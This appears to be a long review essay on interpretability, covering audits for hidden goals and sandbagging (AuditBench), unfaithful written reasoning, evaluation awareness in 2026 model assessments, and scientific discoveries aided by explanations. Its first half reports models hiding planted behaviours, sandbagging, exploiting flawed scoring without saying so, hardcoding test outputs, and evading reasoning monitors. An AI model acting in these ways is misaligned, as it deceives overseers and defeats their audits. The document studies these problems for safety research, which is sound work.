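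Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the aim. Those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. Nanda and colleagues count extracting a hidden goal among the real successes of sparse autoencoders. But the training data contained the documents about reward models, so the exercise can't show how the teams would have done with the model's internals alone. It also can't show how often they would have wrongly judged a sound model faulty, because every team examined the same faulty model.

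In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether auditors could identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. The auditors could not reliably tell these models from ones that were simply weaker. Retraining on correct answers restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement alone didn't prove sandbagging.

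### AuditBench

Exercises with human teams are slow, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the teams with an AI agent and tested it on 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to disclose it.

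The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always converse with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They ran every tool 16 times on every model. Some of the results were:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text outside a conversation | 58.0% |
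| The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Internal activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The techniques in the second, third and fourth rows used a helper model to write a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary conversation.

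None of the best tools looked inside the model. Tools that did helped most with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, agents with internal tools did almost four percentage points worse on average than agents without them. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool did more than 2.1 points better than ordinary conversation.

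Some tools had large effects that the averages don't show. One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only converse with the model. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with an "activation oracle", a language model that describes another model's activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that used only prompts.

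The agent often had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that did nothing but produce the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might have done better. They also warn that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than faults that develop over a model's full training.

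*AuditBench* measures only how well auditors find faults, because all 56 models have one. It can still show how little an unsuccessful search proves. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden fault, and *m* the probability that the audit misses it. If the auditors never raise false alarms, the probability that the model is faulty after they find nothing is

$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)}$$

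Suppose *p* is 20%. With the best tool in the table, *m* is 42%, so an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a fault to 9.5%. At the average success rate for the hardest models, *m* is 77.8% and the probability falls only to 16.3%. An audit would have to catch 99% of faults to lower it to about 0.25%.

Repeating an audit with the same tool helps only so much, because each audit misses the same kinds of fault. If five audits each missed 42% of faults independently, together they would miss only 1.3%. One of the *AuditBench* models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that examine a model's internals helped the agent discover this. When the researchers had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on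 one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Looking inside a model can also show that something thought to be absent is present. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, then check that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined single neurons in models put through this "unlearning" for cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so the models' wrong answers were poor evidence that it was gone. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons could help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in retrained models, partly by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original. That comparison requires an earlier version of the model without those behaviours.

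### Whether written reasoning gives the real cause

Reading a model's written reasoning is much easier than examining its neurons. This worked well in the case of Gemini and the shutdown script, where the researchers could test what they read by changing the instructions. But researchers have known since at least 2023 that written reasoning can leave out the real cause of an answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with prompts that pushed them towards a particular answer, such as worked examples whose correct answer was always "(A)" or a suggestion from the user. This lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answers the models had been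 pushed towards, and only one mentioned the influence.

These models did not have the long training in step-by-step reasoning that later ones received. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested two models that did. The researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In a second experiment, they trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

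These experiments may make written reasoning look worse than it is for harder tasks, because a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). If a model has to write out several steps to do something harmful, a monitor has a good chance of seeing them. When the researchers made the harmful task this difficult, models had trouble hiding what they were doing.

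How much protection this gives depends on what a model can do without writing out its steps, and the newest models can do more. Lindsey's December 2026 reports about Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra both suggest this. They concern how much of a model's reasoning is visible, so they can't be compared directly with the 25% and 39% figures for hints. A developer who showed in 2025 that a model needed written steps for some harmful task would have to repeat the test for every new model.

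Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to keep cheating without writing down its intention. Developers who want to use written reasoning as evidence therefore have a reason not to train on it. Amodei gave a similar warning against training on the results of an internal scan.

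Asking a model directly is even less reliable. The *AuditBench* models rarely disclosed their hidden behaviours after the researchers trained them not to. When the researchers shifted the models' activations towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Complete knowledge of a model's internal workings might establish that a fault is absent, even if reading what the model writes can't. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete knowledge.

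Nanda and colleagues recommend working on practical tasks with measurable results, such as finding a goal planted in a model or stopping a model from acting differently during tests. They think researchers easily fool themselves without such tasks. Their team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by measures such as how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, and learned little about whether the tools were useful. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, no method, including sparse autoencoders, worked better than using a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda and colleagues therefore advise trying the simplest methods first, including reading the model's reasoning. They no longer believe that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour.

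Practical tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test full of such cases and still miss strategic deception. The critique *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further, arguing that the pursuit of practical scores displaces the pursuit of understanding. This happens because internal methods require more resources than simple prompting and have to beat it on the same tasks, so researchers keep whatever raised the score, even if nobody understands the model any better.

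Leo Gao defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), comparing tests of a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be wrong. A proper debugger shows the programmer many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

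Researchers who share this aim look for circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour. To test a circuit, they replace the activity of everything outside it with average values and check whether the behaviour persists. A circuit found in 2022 for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained new models to have simple circuits, so the comparison isn't exact. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

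A commenter on Gao's post doubts that even perfect tools would give people full understanding, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty can require knowing about the whole model. To be certain that a model never deceives users about medicine, for instance, someone would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model could make it do so.

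Christopher Potts is more hopeful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems, and that if biologists aren't discouraged, AI researchers shouldn't be either. This is a good reason to expect progress, but biologists have learned a great deal about cells without being able to rule out undiscovered mechanisms. To claim that a fault is absent, researchers would need to rule out such mechanisms in the part of the system where the fault could be.

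According to *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the dispute continues because the field has never agreed on what would count as success. The two sides seem to have different claims in mind. Partial tools can find faults, and practical tasks measure how often they do. If Gao's circuits ever covered a whole model, they could support claims about what the model will never do.

Nanda's hopes for partial tools are modest. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview, the aim is to detect 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, and to fill the gaps with other techniques. Such a monitor would catch a given dangerous concept on about 81% of occasions. Repeated monitoring would soon catch a concept that the tool recognises but sometimes misses, but would never catch one of the 10% that it doesn't recognise at all.

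Anthropic has moved closer to Nanda's position. In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey gives the interpretability team two main practical aims: detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey and Nanda still differ somewhat on method. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds practical tasks useful for confirming a discovery, but not very helpful during the research that leads to it.

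### Internal analysis in the 2026 assessments

Developers now use internal analysis when they assess new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the evidence showed that the model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that doing so had affected a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

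The analysis reveals a weakness in the audit, because someone who read only the model's words could have missed many of these cases. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Suppose an audit has 1,000 transcripts, and the model acts as if it is in a test in 430 of them. If it misbehaves in 1% of those and 5% of the other 570, the audit will record about 33 cases, or 3.3%. That is the right estimate for real use if awareness has no effect on behaviour, but the rate could be 5% if awareness does have an effect and the model never mistakes real use for a test. Anthropic could test for an effect by suppressing the awareness and repeating the audit, as it did with Sonnet 4.5.

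Anthropic doesn't rely on internal analysis alone to argue that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with four arguments, based on:

- experience with earlier models
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
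- the particular training these models received
- the results of the alignment assessment

Each argument supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Two checks that each miss a fault 20% of the time will both miss it only 4% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but up to 20% of the time if they fail for the same reason. A model's awareness that it is being tested could be such a reason, because it could distort both the alignment assessment and what Anthropic learned from testing earlier models. One limitation listed in the report is that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

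For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, the report makes the weaker claim that expected harm is low. This is easier to defend than claiming that no such misalignment exists, because it can also rely on safeguards that limit the damage.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". The change reflects greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, as the August report had already discussed. The rating therefore changed because of something that models had done. Lindsey's team has recently done a lot of work investigating such incidents. Internal analysis is well suited to this because the investigators already know that a fault exists and where it appeared.

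### Evidence that a fault is absent

A developer who wants to show that a fault is absent should first state the claim precisely enough that a test could prove it wrong. "The model is honest" is too vague. "Fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's reports on code it has written include a false claim that it ran tests" is precise enough, because it specifies the behaviour, the situation and an acceptable rate.

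Next the developer would measure how often the auditors miss this fault. Another team would plant it in many models in different ways, including ways that are hard to detect, and mix these with sound models to measure false alarms. The auditors wouldn't know which were which. If they found the fault in all of 59 independently prepared faulty models, the developer could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 95% of similar ones. To be equally confident of a detection rate of at least 99%, the developer would need them to find it in all of 299.

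These figures apply to the real model only if any fault in it would resemble the planted ones. The developer should therefore use several methods with different weaknesses, such as prompts, internal analysis and searches of the training data, and keep at least one of them out of training. The auditors should also suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. They should first check, on models with known behaviour, that the suppression itself doesn't cause misconduct.

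Detecting rare faults takes far more observations than an audit can provide. A sample of 10,000 reports has a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need to find no cases in about 300,000 randomly chosen reports. Most of these reports would have to come from real use, and an automatic check would have to compare each one with a record of the commands the model ran. The developer would have to restart the count after any change to the model that could affect this behaviour.

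This process would justify a claim about only one fault. To claim that a large model works as intended, the developer would have to repeat the process for every fault on a published list, then keep watching for faults that aren't on it. If new kinds of fault kept turning up in real use, the list would be too short to support the claim, even if the model had done well on every item.

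## Do explanations connect machine learning with other sciences?

Scientists often want to learn from a model something that nobody intended or knew, whereas a developer verifying a model compares it with an intention written down in advance. Scientists use explanations in three ways. They check whether a model relies on things their field has already established. They look for new hypotheses, which count as discoveries only if an experiment or a proof confirms them without relying on the model. Researchers from different fields also use an explanation as a shared account of what the model does, so that a biologist and a programmer can discuss the same thing.

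### Checking a model against known science

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its internal representations for ideas that human players use. They found many strong correspondences, which had emerged during training.

Biologists have run similar checks on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. When a protein folds, amino acids far apart in the sequence can end up side by side. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of a model's strongest attention links joined amino acids close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. This is a correlation, according to the review, so the model has learned something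 related to structure but may not use it to make its predictions.

Sparse autoencoders, which pick out features inside a model, allow a much broader search. *InterPLM* (2024) used them to recover known biology from a protein model. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, that correspond to boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, sites where regulatory proteins attach, and viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Evo 2's features were easier to interpret than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests.

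It is harder to say how much of what a model has learned these features cover. *RumiFold* (2026) presents a language model trained to fold proteins and reason about their function. The paper compares the model's features with a database that describes 100,000 proteins using more than 9,000 labels, such as "binds zinc" or the name of a protein family. Its matching rule assigned labels to 13.7% of the features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or one of its typical parts. The true share may be higher, because the database is incomplete and the rule counts every missing entry against a feature. But the paper does not test what changes when a feature is removed or added, so the labels describe when a feature is active but not what it does.

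*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a looser procedure and gives a very different impression. GPT-5 agents have written a biological description of every one of the 16,384 features in its protein model. This figure and the earlier one come from different models, so they can't be compared directly. Also, a language model asked to describe a feature will usually produce something plausible, and writing a description doesn't test whether it is accurate.

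Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give strong reason for caution. They built baseline autoencoders with either random feature directions or random activity patterns. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation. The gap between 13.7% and 1.1% in the protein model suggests that training can matter much more when researchers check features against an outside database than when they rate how interpretable the features seem.

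### A theorem about knots

The best-documented case of an explanation leading to new knowledge comes from mathematics. A mathematical knot is a closed loop, like a tangled string with its ends joined. To tell knots apart, mathematicians calculate quantities that don't change when someone bends or stretches the string. Some of these are geometric, such as a volume derived from the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that the two kinds were connected in some way that nobody had noticed. They worked as follows:

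1. They trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% by chance, and never wrong by more than 2.
2. They calculated how strongly the network's error responded to a small change in each measurement. Three measurements stood out, all describing the shape of one part of the geometry, called the cusp.
3. A second network, which received only those three, predicted the signature about as well as the first.
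4. The mathematicians found that the three could be combined into a single new quantity, which they named the natural slope. A simple linear model using only the slope was also right 78% of the time.

They then made a conjecture. If σ is the signature and vol the volume, there should be constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ such that, for every knot of the kind they studied,

$$|2\sigma-\text{slope}|<c_1\,\text{vol}+c_2$$

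Several large datasets supported this, including one of about 1.7 million knots. But it was false. The researchers deliberately constructed unusual knots from braids, and some of these broke the rule. They went back to the list of influential measurements, found another one near the top, the injectivity radius (inj), and proved that for some constant *c*

$$|2\sigma-\text{slope}|\le c\;\text{vol}\;\text{inj}^{-3}$$

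The prediction in step 1 showed that a connection probably existed, and the explanation in step 2 showed where to look for it. The mathematicians supplied the slope, the counterexamples and the proof. An explanation that assigns importance to suppressor variables could have led them to a false hypothesis, but this does little harm in mathematics, because a false conjecture can fail a test and can't be proved.

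In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that deep learning played only a small part in the knot result, and that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough. This is plausible, since the final relationship is close to a straight line. A statistician could also have found the three measurements by refitting the model with different measurements left out. The explanation was a quick way to find them, but nobody has shown that it was necessary.

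Davis thought deep learning contributed much more to the second result, which concerns ways of reordering a list. Each pair of orderings has a network diagram, often enormous, and a polynomial that is important in the study of symmetry. Mathematicians had conjectured for 40 years that the polynomial can be calculated from the diagram without the labels on its lines. Davies and colleagues trained a model to predict the polynomial from the unlabelled diagram, then picked out the parts of each diagram that most affected the prediction. One type of line appeared in those parts more often than expected, although the model had never received the labels that distinguish the types.

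This led the mathematicians to a way of dividing every diagram into two simpler parts, and they proved that the polynomial can be calculated from these parts. They also conjectured that any division of this kind gives the right answer, which would settle the old problem. The conjecture held in computer checks of about three million diagrams and more than 130,000 larger ones. People could hardly have found the pattern by looking, because the largest diagrams have more than 360,000 points.

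### Antibiotics found with and without explanations

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Wong, Zheng and colleagues used explanations to search for drugs. They tested 39,312 compounds for their effect on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and on human cells. Neural networks trained on the results then predicted the effects of about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, the explanation was a small fragment of the molecule that still received a high score from the network. A search program looked for this fragment by removing pieces of the molecule and using the network to score what was left.

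The researchers could have chosen which compounds to buy from the scores alone, but they also used the fragments to sort the compounds into families and look for one unlike existing antibiotics. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in families suggested by the fragments. One family worked against MRSA, a form of Staphylococcus aureus that resists common antibiotics, and reduced infections in mice.

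The mouse experiments confirm that the drug works, but they don't show that the explanation was needed to find it. Compounds with a fragment did better than those without, but nobody assigned the fragments at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The earlier discovery of halicin shows that a search can succeed without explanations. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* describes how Stokes and colleagues trained a network on only 2,335 compounds tested against *E. coli* and used it to find halicin, an antibiotic that works in a new way. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* rates halicin's similarity to known antibiotics at about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the opaque model had found more than a variant of an old drug. The review still treats the move to explainable models as a major advance, because the model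 that found halicin did not show why it should work. Chemists who know which fragment is responsible for a drug's effect can try to improve the drug by changing the rest of the molecule, but only laboratory tests can show whether the fragment behind the network's prediction is also the one that affects the bacteria.

### Teaching grandmasters

Go players learned from AlphaGo by studying its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from inside AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best chess players.

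AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along continuations it rejected, and looked for a direction that separated the two using as few activations as possible. They treated each such direction as a possible concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a student, an early and weaker version of AlphaZero, on positions that illustrated it. The student improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers required that the student not already know the concept, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed concepts that they could describe equally well using positions from human games.

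Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. After their first attempt they saw AlphaZero's solutions, and later they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
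| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. For eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant at 0.3, but might not be if the changes were slightly more uneven.

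The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, with no name or description for any concept, so the explanation consisted of choosing examples that shared a concept. It isn't clear that this choice mattered. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, although they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. The grandmasters also had no comparison group that learned from random positions, as the weaker version of AlphaZero did.

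The players may also have learned more than their scores suggest. According to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their later comments but then chose another. One concept involved sacrificing the queen for long-term advantage, which breaks the rule against giving up a valuable piece for less valuable ones. The researchers describe such concepts in words but warn that the descriptions may be incomplete.

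### Features that match nothing known

A feature that matches no entry in a biological database could be a discovery, reflect a gap in the database, or mean nothing. InterPLM found coherent features of this kind and suggests using them to identify new protein motifs, the short patterns that perform particular functions. This would help because finding a motif in the laboratory is slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 the main database for one type of motif contained only about 350.

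Separating discoveries from noise is difficult. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined two models trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Between 41% and 55% of the models' features had no match in the databases. At least 95% of these unmatched features tended to be active together with matched ones. This is weak evidence that they have a biological meaning, because the researchers had sorted nearly all the features into 6 to 12 groups, so almost any feature would have shared a group with a matched one. The researchers concluded that most of the unmatched features are probably not random noise, but that this is far from showing that they mean something.

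Testing a large number of features can produce many false positives. Suppose a biologist tests 16,384 features for a link with heat resistance and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if no feature had such a link, about 819 would pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating features, including experiments that change a feature and measure the effect, don't correct for this.

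*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* shows how explaining a model can produce a usable hypothesis. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and drug makers want them to survive heat. Some of the model's features matched known causes of stability, such as the chemical bonds that hold the chain together. Others pointed to particular amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. A laboratory can test such a link by replacing the amino acid and measuring the temperature at which the protein unfolds.

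Few of the claims about features have been confirmed in the laboratory. The Evo 2 team did confirm there that DNA sequences generated by the model were open or tightly packed in the intended places. But they had guided the design with other predictive models and a search through many candidates, so the result was a success for prediction and did not confirm a claim about features.

### Whether scientists have to understand the model

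In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that what scientists can learn from a model is limited less by its opacity than by a lack of evidence connecting what the model picks up to the phenomenon they are studying. She calls this lack of evidence *link uncertainty*.

Sullivan compares two image classifiers that are about equally opaque. One detects skin cancer. Dermatologists have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is connected to the disease, so the model can help people understand which moles need attention. The other is meant to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its creators suggested that hormones before birth affect both facial features and sexual orientation, but there is little evidence for this, and the model could be responding to grooming or the choice of photograph. It therefore offers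 little understanding, however accurate it is.

The pneumonia model supports her view from the other side, since its asthma rule was easy to read but misleading about asthma.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that Sullivan is right only about a weak kind of understanding. They argue that to explain why something happens, scientists have to understand the network too. In practice, scientists also can't gather evidence for a link until they know what the model is responding to. Researchers studying COVID-19 detectors might have spent years on the link between lungs and diagnosis if they hadn't found that the models were responding to letters printed on the X-rays.

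In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use "interpretability" for the ability to understand or approximate how a model works, and "explainability" for the ability to connect this to existing scientific knowledge. They hold that a genuine discovery requires both, because a claim without interpretability is too vague to check, and one without explainability is a list of numbers without context.

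Explainability in their sense is close to Sullivan's link, but they think scientists can reach it only by first interpreting some part of the model. They don't require full transparency. A fast neural network that imitates a slow simulation of the universe can stay largely opaque, provided it reproduces the simulation's results and physicists know where it stops being reliable, because the science is already in the simulation. Halicin fits their standard less well, because the network's part in finding it was neither interpretable nor explainable, and the knowledge of how the drug works came from biology. The standard seems right for theories but too strict for useful objects such as drugs, which scientists can test directly in a laboratory.

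Vinuesa and colleagues defend giving up some accuracy for a simpler mechanism by citing Kepler's elliptical orbits, which they describe as less accurate than Ptolemy's system. In fact, Kepler's predictions were far better. Copernicus would be a better example, because his system was simpler in conception but not much more accurate than Ptolemy's. They also describe SINDy, a program for symbolic regression. Given measurements of a falling ball and a list of possible terms (a constant, the speed, the speed squared), it looks for the fewest terms that describe the motion. With air resistance, it might keep the constant for gravity and the squared speed for drag. The result is in a form that physicists use, but the program can find it only if the right terms are on the list.

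Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett worry that scientists will overestimate how much they understand, and that science could yield more output but less understanding. Their paper *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) describes three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a model predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those suited to AI tools. They may also treat a tool as objective when it reflects its data and its makers.

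Their argument draws on research about how people think and how scientific communities work, but they don't measure how often these illusions occur in laboratories. Explanations could weaken or strengthen the first illusion. They dispelled it for the COVID-19 detectors, but if people find random features almost as interpretable as trained ones, a biologist could easily believe they had learned something from a meaningless feature.

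Mathematicians now face the same question about proofs. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They said that solving these problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. A computer can check every line of a proof and establish beyond reasonable doubt that a theorem is true, even when nobody can say what idea makes the proof work. By this standard, the natural slope may have mattered more than the theorem about it, because the slope gave mathematicians a new quantity to think with.

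### What social science knows about explanation

Psychologists and philosophers had studied explanation for decades before computer scientists needed it. Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), reviewed more than 250 publications from these fields and complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He drew four main conclusions:

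- People ask why one thing happened *instead of another*, even when they don't mention the alternative.
- They don't want every cause. They select one or two, and their selection is biased in predictable ways.
- Causes satisfy them more than probabilities do. The statement that most compounds of this type kill bacteria doesn't explain why this one does, unless it comes with a reason.
- Explaining is social. It resembles a conversation, in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes.

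These conclusions suggest why common methods can disappoint scientists. Suppose a chemist wants to know why one compound kills bacteria while a nearly identical one does not. SHAP compares the first compound with an average one, so most of its answer may concern features that the chemist's two compounds share. A better answer would cover only the differences between them. Counterfactual explanations come closer to this, as long as they use the second compound as the alternative.

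Miller reports that people often prefer explanations that are simple, general and consistent with their beliefs, and that truth does not always decide which ones they accept. A tool designed only to satisfy these preferences could produce the illusions that Messeri and Crockett describe. But the most valuable explanations may be those that contradict what a scientist believes; the grandmasters, for example, called some of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural".

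### Teams from different fields

Most of the successful cases involved mixed teams. At DeepMind, Davies worked with mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney. The interpretability company Goodfire trained the autoencoder for Evo 2 together with biologists at the Arc Institute. Goodfire later used Evo 2's representations to explain predictions about genetic variants in terms geneticists already use, by naming the biological features that each variant disrupts.

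Such teams seem to divide the work roughly as Gambhir and colleagues describe, with machine-learning researchers finding out what the network responds to and specialists working out what that means. In the knot project, the machine-learning researchers could list influential measurements, but it took mathematicians to see that three of them formed a slope. This interpretation is hard to automate, and the nanobody researchers still relied heavily on experts to work out by hand what each feature meant.

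These accounts come from teams that succeeded, so they don't show how often explanations fail to help. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) provide some more systematic evidence from industry in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They interviewed 22 practitioners and found that interpreting a model often involved people in different roles comparing their ideas of how it worked. These people used explanations to build trust in one another as well as in the model. This supports the idea of a shared account, although the interviews can't show whether the teams made better decisions as a result.

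Explanations can also spread mistakes from one field to another. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about their use of two interpretability tools. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. If a data scientist misunderstands a SHAP chart and presents it to a biologist, the biologist would find it hard to notice the mistake.

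### Whether explanation speeds discovery

None of these cases compares scientists who had explanations with similar scientists who had only predictions. Researchers could make that comparison by giving many teams the same model, data and budget for experiments, and randomly assigning them to three groups. One group would get predictions and could run the model on any input. Another would also get explanations. The third would get fake explanations in the same format, such as features with random directions. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that people would find the fake ones almost as convincing as real ones.

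The researchers would count confirmed findings per month of work and per experiment, along with the false leads. Suppose 10% of the compounds chosen from predictions alone work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, the researchers would need to test about 690 compounds in each group, whereas Wong and colleagues tested 283 in total. They would need even more if each team's choices resemble one another.

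It would be cheaper to start with an experiment in chess. Several hundred strong amateurs could study AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles. Half would get puzzles chosen to illustrate a concept, and the rest would get equally difficult puzzles chosen without a concept in mind. Both groups would see surprising moves, so any tendency to look for strange ideas would affect them equally. If the first group did better on new puzzles based on the concept, the players would have learned something from the concept itself.

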